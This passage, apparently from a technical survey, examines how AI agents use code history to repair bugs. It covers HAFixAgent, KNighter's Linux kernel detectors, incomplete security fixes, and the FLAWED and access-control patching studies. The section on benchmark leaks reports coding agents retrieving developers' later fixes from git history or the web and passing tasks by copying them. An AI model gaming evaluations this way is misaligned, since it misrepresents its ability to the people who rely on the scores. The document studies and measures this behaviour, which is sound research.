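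Unexpectedly, DeepSeek's small Java gain came entirely from bugs whose fixes only added lines. On these 246 bugs, the version with the diff fixed 174, compared with 147 without history, a lead of 27. Its lead over the whole Java set was only 23, so it must have done slightly worse on the other bugs (371 fixes against 375), where blame could find the last commit to touch the faulty lines. DeepSeek's gain therefore probably didn't come from seeing the commit that introduced the bug.

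The researchers read the records of runs in which only a version of the agent with history succeeded. In the clearest example, from the data library pandas, a function had lost a default setting. The agent found the setting in an older version of the function and restored it. This is about the closest the study comes to recovering a developer's intent from history, and Shi and colleagues describe it as an exception. In most of the cases they sampled, the past commit pointed the agent to the right function or to an earlier change behind the fault, and the agent then devised its own fix. A commit can help in this way even if the model can't infer why the developer made it.

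### Three attempts against one

The results look much better when the three forms are counted together. DeepSeek fixed 684 Java bugs with at least one form of history and 522 without history. For Python, the figures are 463 and 373. Shi and colleagues conclude that the three forms complement each other because each helps with different bugs.

But this compares up to three attempts with one. An agent with three tries at a bug will usually succeed more often than an agent with one, whatever the instructions contain. Shi and colleagues did not report results for three attempts without history, so the gap of 162 Java bugs can't be attributed to history.

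Their cost figures allow a rough estimate of how many bugs two attempts would fix. To save money, one can run the three forms of history in order and stop at the first patch that passes. On the Java bugs this took an average of 1.64 runs per bug, or about 1,400 runs in all. The first run, with function names, fixed 530 of the 854 bugs and left 324 for the second. Subtracting these first and second runs from the total leaves about 223 third runs, so the first two forms together must have fixed about 631 bugs.

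Between them, a DeepSeek run without history and a run with it fixed 628 to 633 Java bugs, depending on the form of history. Swapping one of the two history runs for a run without history therefore made no visible difference. For Python, two runs with different forms of history fixed about 445 bugs, while one run with history and one without fixed 432 to 440, a small advantage for history. Much of the gain from combining runs, at least on the Java bugs, may come from trying again with different instructions.

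Shi and colleagues argue against this explanation. They set each model to choose its most likely output at every step, which should make repeated runs similar, so they attribute the differences between runs to the history. They acknowledge, however, that the same settings don't guarantee identical runs. Any extra text can also change what an agent does, even text unrelated to the bug. The diff version fixed 109 Java bugs that the version without history missed, but it missed 86 that the other version fixed.

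A second experiment casts further doubt on the role of history. In practice nobody knows in advance which lines the fix will change, so the researchers used the ten most suspicious lines instead of the exact ones the developers had changed. A tool chose these ten by looking for lines that many failing tests and few passing tests run. Only about 30% of the bugs had any of the changed lines among the ten, so blame must often have led to an unrelated commit.

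If history helped because of its content, its advantage should have shrunk. In single runs it mostly did, and history gave a clear benefit in only one of the six combinations of model and language. Yet DeepSeek's combined lead over one run without history grew from 159 to 213 on the same Java bugs. Repeated attempts would better explain this growth, since they help more when each attempt is less certain. Testing three runs without history, or three with randomly chosen commits, would settle the question.

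Repeated attempts also depend more on the tests, which determine which patch is kept. Shi and colleagues checked 144 of the test-passing patches by hand and judged 59.7% correct, almost the same share as Ruan and colleagues found for SpecRover. For Java, the share was about the same with history (70%) as without it (72%). For Python, 57% of the sampled patches were correct with history, but only 22% without it.

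The Python result may be the study's best evidence that history conveys intent. The researchers withheld any description of the Python bugs to avoid giving away the answer, so without history the agent had only the code, the failing tests and the location of the fault. A past commit could well be its best clue, then, to what the developers wanted beyond the few inputs the tests cover. But the 22% is only four of 18 patches, so a larger sample might show a much smaller difference.

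### When the history contains the answer

HAFixAgent shows the model a commit from before the fix. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents taking that benchmark could also look at later commits, including the fix itself. Each task gives the agent a copy of a project as it stood just before developers fixed a certain bug, but the copies still contained those later commits. In one run, on the testing tool pytest, an agent noted that later versions had already fixed the bug it was working on and decided to apply the same fix.

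The benchmark's maintainers replied that they had tried to remove the later history and thought their code had done so. They said that only recent models had begun to exploit the history that remained, in a tiny fraction of runs, but the original report was based on a quick search, with no automatic way to check earlier runs. The maintainers issued new copies without the later commits and made further repairs in early 2026.

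In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a check on how often submitted patches contained the developers' fix word for word, ignoring comments. On SWE-bench Verified, the average was 6.7% of the 500 tasks, and no submission exceeded 13% except one that had uploaded the wrong file. SpecRover's patches were identical to the developers' in nine of the 300 Lite tasks (3%), slightly below the 4% average for that set. These low rates make wholesale copying unlikely in those submissions, but they don't rule out copying with small changes. A one-line fix can also match by coincidence.

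The problem returned in later benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* traced the leak it found to code that had removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. SWE-Bench Pro had the same kind of leak. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on that benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web, rather than worked it out. The agent searched the project's history for the later commit in only 9% of all runs, so cleaning the history alone would not have prevented most of the copying.

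When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The newer models seem to have been much more likely to look for an existing answer, or better at finding one, although Jain notes that instructions also affect how much agents copy. For example, telling an agent to keep working without stopping increased copying.

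An agent that copies a fix may still have been able to write one itself. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs relied on retrieval, it used retrieval to solve about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model copied the developers' solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks, and still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

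A copied fix, though, is no evidence that an agent can infer intent, even when the agent could have fixed the bug without copying. The developers' own fix matches their intent almost by definition, so an agent that copies it will pass the strictest tests and appear to have worked out what the developers wanted. Comparing the two patches by hand, as was done for SpecRover, can expose a patch that overfits the tests, but it will find a copied patch equivalent to the developers' fix without revealing that it was copied.

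This kind of leak is easier to fix than memorisation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* points out that the agent doesn't need to remember anything from training, because the answer is in its working environment. Researchers can therefore run the same tasks with and without the later commits and measure the difference. The paper's cleaned version keeps the code and its earlier history and removes only the later history.

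Many researchers remove much more. Le and colleagues replace the whole history with one commit that contains the faulty code, and Jain does the same. This is reasonable, since an older commit can also contain the answer when an old bug returns. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead describes forbidding the Git commands that display past commits and failing any otherwise successful run that uses them. These precautions make a score a more trustworthy measure of repair, but they also remove the evidence of intent that a maintainer would use. In the booking program, an agent under such rules could not read about the March attempt or its revert.

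Removing only the later commits leaves the agent with roughly what a developer would have had at the time, but the model may still have memorized a well-known project. Jain prefers tasks from private code because there is no public fix to find or memorize. The later commits still have to be removed, but agents can then use the history and their other tools as they would at work.

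## Turning past fixes into bug detectors: KNighter and the Linux kernel

While HAFixAgent uses an old commit to help repair one known bug, KNighter starts from a repair developers have already made and searches the rest of the project for the same fault. In *KNighter*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system and has over 30 million lines of code.

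KNighter has a model write a small program, called a detector, that searches for one kind of fault. The detector plugs into the Clang Static Analyzer, an existing tool that examines code without running it by following the paths the program could take. Once the detector exists, each search needs only ordinary computing time, whereas Yang and colleagues estimate that having a model read all the kernel's code directly could cost hundreds of dollars for one thorough scan.

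### From one missing check to a rule

The paper's main example begins with a fix to a driver, the code through which the kernel operates a device. The driver calls `devm_kzalloc`, a kernel function that reserves memory and returns its address. If the reservation fails, the function returns null, an address that points to nothing, and using that address can crash the system. The driver used the address without checking it, so a developer added a check (shortened here):

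```diff
 spi_bus->spi_int[iter] = devm_kzalloc(...);
+if (!spi_bus->spi_int[iter])
+    return -ENOMEM;
```

If the address is null, the driver now stops and reports that it is out of memory.

The fix's immediate purpose was to prevent a crash in this driver. From it, KNighter inferred the rule that any driver must check the result of `devm_kzalloc` before using it. The detector built on this rule found three new bugs. One was in an audio driver for Qualcomm chips. The driver stored a value in newly reserved memory without checking that the reservation had succeeded. Developers added the missing check, and the bug received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

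The model had little to infer in this case. KNighter gives it the commit message and the whole changed function along with the diff, and this commit's message already explains that `devm_kzalloc` can fail and that the code needs a null check. The model only had to generalize this to other calls to `devm_kzalloc`, and it may also have learned in training that memory allocations can fail. Yang and colleagues did not test the system without commit messages, so their results don't show how well it infers a rule from the diff alone.

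Even an easily inferred rule can be useful if nobody has applied it systematically. Developers had fixed this omission at least six times since 2017. Smatch, a widely used kernel analysis tool, could not find it because its expert-written rules did not cover the possibility that `devm_kzalloc` returns null.

The fix also fits the broader rule that code must check any result that might be null. A detector for that rule would need to know which of the kernel's many functions can return null, and under what conditions. Yang and colleagues doubted that a model could write such a detector reliably, so KNighter prompts the model for a specific fault pattern. The developer would probably have agreed with the broader rule too, but KNighter's version covers only the part that a short program can check.

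A narrow rule misses the same mistake with other functions. According to *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the kernel function `create_singlethread_workqueue` can also return null, and developers had added a missing null check after calls to it in 16 fixes. The `devm_kzalloc` detector would have found none of those bugs, and KNighter would have needed one of the 16 fixes as a new starting point.

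### Writing the detector and testing it on the original fix

After stating the fault, the model writes a plan for detecting it and then the detector's code. When the analyzer reaches a call to `devm_kzalloc`, the detector marks the returned memory as unchecked. It changes the mark to checked if the execution path then passes through a null check, and issues a warning if the path uses memory that is still unchecked. The detector also tracks copies of the address in other variables, since a check on one copy covers the others.

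To help the model with this, the researchers spent about 40 hours preparing a template, nine helper functions and three worked examples. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and up to five chances to repair it.

KNighter then runs the detector on the files that the fix changed, as they stood before and after the fix. The detector passes if it gives fewer warnings after the fix than before, and fewer than 50 after. If it fails, KNighter starts over, making up to ten attempts in total. The test treats the developers' fix as correct, so nobody has to ask the developers what they meant.

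The test is lenient, since a detector that gives 40 warnings before the fix and 39 after it would pass. It also can't distinguish between rules that fit the fix, so a detector for the broad null rule and one for `devm_kzalloc` could both pass.

The test can also reject a correct rule if the fix was partial. Suppose the developer of the booking program wanted any text that does not name a real day to produce `None`. A detector for that rule should warn about `parse_date` before the May commit, because blank text crashes the program, and after it, because "tomorrow" still does. It would fail the test because it gives one warning each time. A detector that looks only for blank text would pass, although it enforces less than the developer wanted.

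### Refinement and results

If a detector passes, KNighter runs it on the rest of the kernel for up to an hour or until it has issued 100 warnings. A detector that issues fewer than 20 warnings counts as usable. If it issues 20 or more, a model judges a sample of five and accepts the detector if at most one is a false alarm. Otherwise the model revises the detector, for up to three rounds.

In one case, the `devm_kzalloc` detector flagged a function that did check for null, with the line `if (unlikely(!pmx))`. The detector failed to recognise the check because of `unlikely`, which tells the compiler that a condition is rarely true but doesn't change its meaning. The model identified the false alarm and revised the detector to handle `unlikely`. KNighter accepts a revision only if the false alarm disappears and the detector still passes the test on the original fix. Without the second requirement,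 the model could remove false alarms by making the detector miss real bugs too.

The main evaluation used 61 fixes covering ten kinds of bug. KNighter produced detectors that passed the before-and-after test for 39 of them. Of those detectors, 26 were usable immediately and another 11 became usable after refinement. With OpenAI's o3-mini, writing the detectors cost about $0.24 per fix.

Yang and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of about 35%. They measured 32% (29 of 90 reports), but only after a model had filtered out warnings it classified as false. In a separate test of this filter, only seven (9%) of 79 unfiltered warnings from the 39 detectors were real bugs. The filter kept all seven and removed 50 of the 72 false alarms. A maintainer would have had 29 warnings to read instead of 79, though 22 of them would still have been false.

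In total, KNighter's detectors found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years. By publication, developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues reported CVE numbers for 16 of the bugs; in the final version, they reported 30, with the other totals unchanged. Fixes for missing null checks had proved especially productive, so the researchers added 100 more to the original 61 fixes, and the added fixes led to 30 of the 92 bugs.

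Smatch found none of the bugs that KNighter found, even though it issued 4,840 errors and warnings. This suggests that past fixes contain knowledge that the experts who wrote Smatch's rules had not yet included. Most of the 92 bugs KNighter found were in drivers (67), and most involved null addresses (54).

### Where the detectors went wrong

KNighter produced no valid detector for 22 of the 61 fixes. Yang and colleagues attributed only two of these failures to a wrong description of the bug, seven to a wrong plan and 13 to faulty code. The system struggled most with bugs in which a program uses memory after releasing it or writes past the end of a reserved area. Detecting these often requires knowing exact sizes or how parts of the program running at the same time interact.

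Inferring the rule may be harder than these figures suggest, because the test on the original fix can't catch every wrong rule. Some mistakes appear only when a detector runs on other code. Of the 29 false alarms, five came from an imprecise rule, six from applying the rule too broadly, and 18 from mishandling the conditions for a warning, for example by overlooking an earlier check.

One false alarm came from a detector based on a fix titled "ice: Fix freeing uninitialized pointers". The original function had a variable meant to hold a memory address, and the program would automatically release the memory at that address when the function ended. But the function could end before the variable received a value, and the program would then try to release memory at a meaningless address. The detector flagged another function whose variable also started without a value, but that function was safe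 because every path gave the variable a value before the function could end. The detector did not check for this difference, and the filtering model missed it too.

### Successors in 2026

Faulty code was the main cause of failure, so one solution is to have the model write less code. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *TyPatch*, found good evidence for this when they had two newer models use KNighter's method to write 20 detectors from another fix that added a missing check after `devm_kzalloc`. All 20 plans correctly described the missing check and all 20 detectors compiled, but only two detectors could tell the buggy code from the fixed code.

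In TyPatch, the model writes only a short rule that says which object to track, which actions change its state and which state is a bug. For example, the pointer returned by `devm_kzalloc` starts as "maybe null". It becomes "not null" on the path where a check succeeds, and using it while it is "maybe null" is a bug. The researchers wrote a single analyzer that applies all such rules and handles the difficult task of following each object through the program.

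Three models wrote 249 rules from 100 past fixes, which led to the discovery of 559 distinct bugs in a 2025 version of the kernel. Developers have confirmed 121 so far. Wang and colleagues compared every rule with its original fix and judged that 236 (95%) preserved the essential fault. The other 13 rules produced 340 findings, only one of which was a real bug. Preserving the fault therefore seems nearly necessary for finding bugs, but it is far from sufficient. Only about 8% of all findings were real, even after the researchers excluded six rules that each produced more than 2,000 raw reports.

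The researchers also ran both systems on 38 of KNighter's fixes, without filtering the reports:

| Model and system | Fixes that gave a working rule or detector | Reports | Real bugs among the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, TyPatch | 31 | 4,584 | 214 (4.7%) |
| GPT-5.5, KNighter | 27 | 4,804 | 15 (0.3%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, TyPatch | 25 | 1,735 | 158 (9.1%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, KNighter | 23 | 2,178 | 58 (2.7%) |

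TyPatch did better with both models and used about a tenth as much model input and output. Its results also support KNighter's focus on narrow rules, since three broad rules produced 2,729 of the 4,584 reports with GPT-5.5. Unlike a complete detector, however, TyPatch's shorter format can't express rules about sizes or numerical limits.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, address a different weakness. A detector can match the visible edit in a fix without capturing why that edit makes the code safe. Their example is a display driver that loops through a list and may read both the current item and the next one at each step. At the last item, the second read goes past the end of the list. Developers fixed this by ending the loop one step earlier. KNighter's detector looked for an `if` statement protecting the second read. Neither version had one, so the detector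 warned about both, even though the shorter loop had made the read safe.

Their system, SemWeaver, revises such detectors using information the analyzer has already computed, such as a map of the possible paths through the code. The revised detector compares the length of the list with the furthest position the loop can read. It was right on all 114 small test programs with variations of this code, while the detector from KNighter's own refinement was right on 56.

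The overall results are less impressive. Yi and colleagues started with 39 KNighter detectors, none of which warned about the faulty version while staying silent on the fixed one. SemWeaver succeeded in revising five of them to do this and KNighter's refinement two, but a variant of SemWeaver without the analyzer's internal information succeeded with eight. Much of SemWeaver's advantage over KNighter may come from its continuing to revise detectors that give no warnings, which KNighter's refinement leaves unchanged.

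A larger test found that detectors often pass on the original fix but fail other checks. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks based on fixed vulnerabilities in 167 projects and five groups of programming languages. On average, 74% of the agents' attempts produced a detector that could tell the vulnerable code from the fixed code, but only 32% passed every check. The best combination of model and agent software, which used Claude Opus 4.8, reached 45%.

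The full set of checks also covers how the agent worked, so some of this gap has nothing to do with the rule. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, He and colleagues also give a score that leaves out the checks on how the agent worked. The model passed the before-and-after test on 91% of tasks and the remaining checks on 49%. Nearly half of the detectors that passed on the original fix therefore had some other serious fault, such as too many false alarms or a poor description of the vulnerability.

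The agents probably owe little of their success to remembering the published vulnerabilities. After the researchers renamed the functions and variables in 100 tasks, two models could rarely recall the CVE number, but their success rates fell by only two or three percentage points. On KNighter's 61 fixes, an agent using the researchers' library of written guidance produced 49 valid detectors, compared with 41 for KNighter running on the same model. Without the library, the agent produced only 18, so models still seem to depend heavily on human instructions for this work.

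Researchers are also trying the approach outside the kernel. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026), for example, models write detectors for Android apps from plain-language descriptions rather than from fixes.

### Maintainers and attackers

Maintainers can read a detector, see why it gave a warning and correct the rule if it is wrong. KNighter's detectors average about 126 lines. Maintainers can also rerun them on every new version without paying for a model, which helps in a project where new contributors keep making the same mistakes. A small pilot in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte et al., 2026) suggests that written rules can catch future bugs. Rules that a model had developed from older code detected 10 of 19 vulnerabilities introduced later.

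New changes still need review, even with detectors of this kind. *Learning From Developers* (2026) describes FLINT, a system that reviews proposed kernel patches. KNighter looks for logic errors in existing code, while FLINT can also find poor design and violations of coding conventions.

The same detector would help an attacker, because its output is a list of places where a known mistake may remain. The kernel's code and history are public, as is KNighter, and the cost of $0.24 per fix is no obstacle. False alarms may also burden an attacker less than they burden maintainers, because an attacker can stop after finding one useful bug, while maintainers want to find them all.

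Even when a warning is correct, the detector doesn't show whether an outsider can trigger the bug or gain anything from it. A missing check after `devm_kzalloc` matters only when the memory reservation fails, and the usual result is a crash. So many of the 92 bugs are probably of little use to an attacker.

Maintainers can also run a detector before they publish a fix and repair any related bugs at the same time, which gives them a head start over attackers who rely on the public history. Nobody used this head start well in the `devm_kzalloc` case, where the fixes had been public since 2017 and KNighter still found three more bugs of the same kind years later.

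An attacker doesn't need a detector that other people can read or rerun, and could have an agent look for related flaws directly. The extra work of writing a detector mainly benefits people who will maintain the same code for years.

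## Fixes that solve only part of the problem

KNighter treats the developers' fix as correct and looks for the same mistake elsewhere, but the fix may be incomplete. A partial fix still shows what its author was trying to achieve, and anyone who works out that aim can compare the code with it and look for missed cases before a customer runs into them. The May commit in the booking program misses such a case if the developer meant "tomorrow" to produce `None` too.

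When the fault is a vulnerability, the gap is more serious, because users who install the fix believe they are safe.

### Incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel

For *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 26 security fixes to the Linux kernel that needed a later correction. They searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for kernel fixes described as "incomplete" or "incorrect". The paper appeared in November 2025, but the team finished the work in August 2022. The paper's definition of an incomplete fix covers more than partial fixes. Eleven of the 26 left some of the original flaws in place, while the other 15 repaired the flaw wrongly or introduced a new one.

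The researchers found three common causes. One is that the crash misled the developer. In a 2015 case, the kernel crashed because it used a null address, and the first fix was aimed at the null address itself. The correct fix added a lock, which keeps two parts of the kernel from using the same data at once. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually have to revert a fix like the first one and start again.

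In other cases the developer understood the cause but overlooked similar code. One fix corrected a flaw in several of the kernel's filesystems but not in tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Another fix reached the main version of the kernel, but nobody copied it to one release of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution.

The remaining cause is a mistake in writing the fix. In the oldest case, from 2005, the kernel could leak old data through two padding fields that it never cleared. Because of a spelling error, the fix cleared the first field twice and the second not at all. Clearing the same field twice is useless, so the diff alone makes it almost certain that the author meant to clear both. The error still went uncorrected for more than four years.

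These causes require different things of a model. For the spelling error, it only has to detect that the diff doesn't do what its author plainly intended. For tmpfs, it has to infer the intended rule and identify the other code the rule covers. Where the crash led the developer to the wrong diagnosis, inferring intent isn't enough. A model that faithfully completed the first 2015 fix would have repeated the developer's error.

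Developers took 50 to 200 days to correct most of the 26 fixes, though a few corrected theirs on the same day. These delays cover only gaps that somebody found and labelled, so they probably make incomplete fixes look easier to find than they are. The paper's finding that such fixes have become rarer since 2010 has the same problem, because people may not have noticed the recent ones yet.

To find more cases, the researchers ran FixMiner on the fixes for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities. This existing tool reduces each change to an abstract pattern, such as adding a condition to an `if` statement. They used no language model. When a fix repeated the same pattern in many files, they checked by hand whether it had missed a similar file, and they found two incomplete fixes this way.

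One example is a 2017 memory management fix that developers repeated for 12 types of processor. In 2018, contributors added support for another type, NDS32, reusing existing code but leaving out the fix. The 2017 fix was complete when developers made it and became partial only when the kernel gained new code that also needed it.

The other finding concerned control messages for television receivers. A valid message has at most six bytes, but several drivers accepted up to 15. The fix corrected some of these drivers and left others with a wrong limit or no limit. Maintainers later added missing checks in an ordinary commit without requesting a CVE number. Someone relying on the vulnerability databases would therefore think the first fix was enough, but the version history shows it was incomplete.

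Two finds from 1,615 vulnerabilities is a small yield, but the method can detect an omission only if the fix repeated the same edit in several places. It would miss the spelling error, for example. AI agents that search for what a fix missed don't have this restriction.

### How often attackers use what is left

Attackers exploit incomplete fixes. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (2022), Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's zero-day research team, reviewed the 18 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in the first half of that year. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. For all of 2022, Google counted 17 such variants among 41 zero-days.

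In two of Stone's cases, in Windows and Chrome, the earlier patch had blocked the known exploit's route but didn't fix the underlying fault, and attackers reached it by another route. A case in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, resembles the NDS32 one. Developers fixed the flaw completely in 2013, reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code, and fixed it again in 2022 after attackers had used it. The people who reorganised the code presumably didn't know what the older lines were for.

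These counts include only detected attacks and predate the recent surge in vulnerabilities found with AI. They are good evidence that incomplete patching was a serious problem in 2022, but a poor guide to the share today.

### The FLAWED study

If human developers often stop too early, a model that understood the whole purpose of a fix would be very useful. 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested whether models can do this in its FLAWED study, first published in August 2026 as *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet). The figures below come mainly from the company's revised account, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (October 2026).

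The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, one each in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI, and Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI. They required each official fix to involve several files, functions or code paths. All six vulnerabilities became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

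The two models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each with the access settings its developer offers for security work. Both companies have since released stronger models, which the study did not test.

Each model attempted to fix each vulnerability 540 times, 20 for each combination of three ways of working and nine sets of instructions. Depending on the way of working, the model wrote a patch in one pass, could revise it after an automatic check, or could explore freely. The instructions imitated different developers, and some contained incorrect information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

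A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. This standard roughly tests whether the patch enforces the intended rule, with the official fix as the main evidence of that rule. Of the 6,080 remaining patches, 26.0% met this standard. Another 20.1% closed the vulnerability but also changed something they shouldn't have, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input, much as the booking program's March commit rejected short dates. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both.

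Patches left the vulnerability open far more often than they added a new one; graders found new vulnerabilities in only 4.5% of patches. The models often repaired only one of several vulnerable paths, in effect treating the example they had been given as the whole problem.

Even a patch that closed every known path could be fragile. For the Spring AI vulnerability, both models often altered selected characters in the user's input to keep it from harming the component that evaluates expressions. A proper fix would have replaced that component with a restricted version. The filter stops the reported attack, but a different input might still get through. 1Password found this kind of weakness in more than a third of the patches that had closed the vulnerability. According to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet said that only about 17%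 of the successful patches dealt with the root cause. I suspect this is the share of all patches, because 26% minus a third of itself is about 17%.

The success rate also depended on the instructions. It was 15% when they gave incorrect information about the cause or the fix and 31% when the information was correct, so even models given correct information usually failed to complete the fix. The benefit of correct guidance is uncertain, because flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post about the August version of the paper, quotes 65.0% for correct guidance and 15.2% for wrong guidance. The 31% and 65.0% figures may cover different sets of instructions. Either way, the models tended to follow a confident but wrong explanation, and a misleading commit message or bug report could presumably have the same effect.

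### Disputes over the FLAWED figures

The grading is a weakness. The two tested models each graded their own patches and the other's, and the researchers averaged the results. As flyingpenguin points out, the paper reports that these grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time.

The answer key was also wrong in one case. The Linux maintainers had fixed a vulnerability called Copy Fail by reverting an earlier change, but the revert contained a small counting error, which they corrected in the next commit. The graders received the uncorrected revert as the answer key. Of the 783 patches for this vulnerability that the researchers checked, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in only 24. An official fix is good evidence of what the maintainers wanted, but it can still contain mistakes.

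This error makes the models look better than they were, but not by much. Even if the graders had marked all 224 missed cases as successes, removing them would lower the overall success rate only from 26% to about 22%. Grading mistakes on the Chrome vulnerability also make the models look better. Around 40% of the patches with the right general design only moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders accepted many of these.

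Other criticisms suggest that the study underestimates the models. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The review found that the researchers sometimes told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and used only the default reasoning settings. It also found that 86% of the patches it examined (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

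As the review acknowledges, blocking one exploit is not a full repair. Although the 86% and 1Password's figures cover different numbers of patches, the difference between them indicates that the models were good at stopping the immediate attack but much worse at implementing the rule that the official fix enforced.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits was both OpenAI's partner in a patching project discussed in FLAWED and the most recent former employer of FLAWED's authors. Hussain's complaint, however, is that the paper lacks rigour, because it overlooks directly relevant research and its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry.

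The study has no human comparison either, so nobody knows how often experienced developers would succeed on these six vulnerabilities at the first attempt. The Copy Fail revert shows that they can fail too. I would treat the 26% as a rough estimate for difficult vulnerabilities under mixed conditions, not as a general success rate for AI patches.

A broader test gives higher figures. *PatchBench* (2026) contains 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C and C++ projects. It moves known vulnerabilities into different code and alters the code around them, so that memorised fixes help less. Its checks also take into account that one underlying fault can show up in several ways. According to Wheeler, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

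Performance is improving quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* compares agents on the same 63 vulnerabilities. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, patched about 52% correctly, while the best agents of early 2026, which are now out of date, patched about 71% correctly.

### Patches that did more than the official fix

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a model's patch did more than the developers' own. The study tested models on vulnerabilities that let people read or change things they have no right to, such as another patient's medical record. The program doesn't crash when this happens. The request is wrong only because the application's owners didn't want that person to make it, so a repair depends directly on what the owners intended.

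The study makes this precise. Let P(q) be the decision that the owners intend for a request q, and let C(q) be the decision that the code makes. Each decision is either "allow" or "deny". Two kinds of request are then mistakes:

- **Wrongly allowed:** P(q) = deny, but C(q) = allow.
- **Wrongly denied:** P(q) = allow, but C(q) = deny.

An application has an access-control vulnerability if it allows at least one request that it should deny. A successful repair must deny every request that exploits the reported vulnerability, without denying any legitimate request that worked before. Developers can test which requests the program allows by running it, but the policy for which requests it should allow is rarely written down, and the source code is often the only real record of it. This makes the policy hard to infer, because the model's main evidence for it is the same code the model has to correct.

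Under this definition, a patch can pass even if a related vulnerability still lets through requests the application should refuse, provided that the report didn't include that vulnerability. A patch can therefore fix everything in the report and still do only part of what the owners wanted.

The researchers collected 46 past vulnerabilities from six applications, including the medical records system OpenEMR and the file-storage system Nextcloud. For each, they wrote one program that attempts the attack and another that checks whether legitimate users can still do what they could before. They tested eight models and two commercial agents, three times on each vulnerability, without internet access.

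When the models had to answer in one turn and saw only the files that the official fix had changed, they repaired 38% of the vulnerabilities on average. Some patches failed simply because they did not match the existing code closely enough to be applied. When the models could correct such errors and ask for other files from the project, the average rose to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best, repairing 79% with the same model. Much of the initial failure therefore had little to do with understanding the owners' policy.

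One model's patch for a 2023 vulnerability in Apache InLong, a system for moving data between programs, also closed a second access-control flaw. The official fix had left that flaw open, and nobody had noticed it for over three years. The researchers reported it to the project, and it received its own CVE number.

This shows that a model's patch can cover more of the intended rule than the official fix does, but not that the model understood the rule. The researchers describe the second repair as incidental. A check at a point that many requests pass through protects all of them, including ones the patch's author never considered, while a check inside one operation protects only that operation. A model could choose the shared point out of habit and get the wider protection as a side effect. To show understanding, it would have to identify the other path as vulnerable before being told.

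### Why the results differ

The two studies are hard to compare directly, but a difference in the models can't explain the gap, since both tested Claude Opus 4.8. The conditions were quite different:

| | 1Password | Liu, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Six, chosen because the fixes were complex | 46, not chosen for complexity |
| Age | Weeks old | Some several years old |
| Information for the model | Sometimes deliberately wrong | Public description of the flaw and the attack |
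| What a patch had to do | Close all known paths and preserve behaviour | Stop the tested attack and preserve the affected function |
| Success rate | 26% overall | 79% for the best agent |

Different standards of success probably explain much of the gap. A patch that handles only the reported attack can pass the access-control test if it doesn't affect legitimate users, but it fails in FLAWED if another known path remains open. The 86% figure from Trail of Bits suggests that the FLAWED patches would have done far better on a test based on one attack. The choice of vulnerabilities also matters, because a model can't miss a second path if there is only one.

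Memorization may also have helped, since the fixes for the older access-control flaws had been public for years. The InLong patch is an exception, at least for the second flaw, because no fix for that flaw existed.

The type of flaw may matter too, and access-control flaws may be easier for a model to fix than memory flaws. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, argues that the easy flaws are those a program can find without knowing what the software is for or who should be allowed to do what. Access-control flaws require that knowledge, which should make them harder, but the description of the flaw often supplies it. For example, a model can learn what the policy should forbid from a report that one user can read another's private notes. The application may also contain the right check in a neighbouring operation, which the model can copy, whereas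 a flaw in Chrome's handling of memory may offer no such example.

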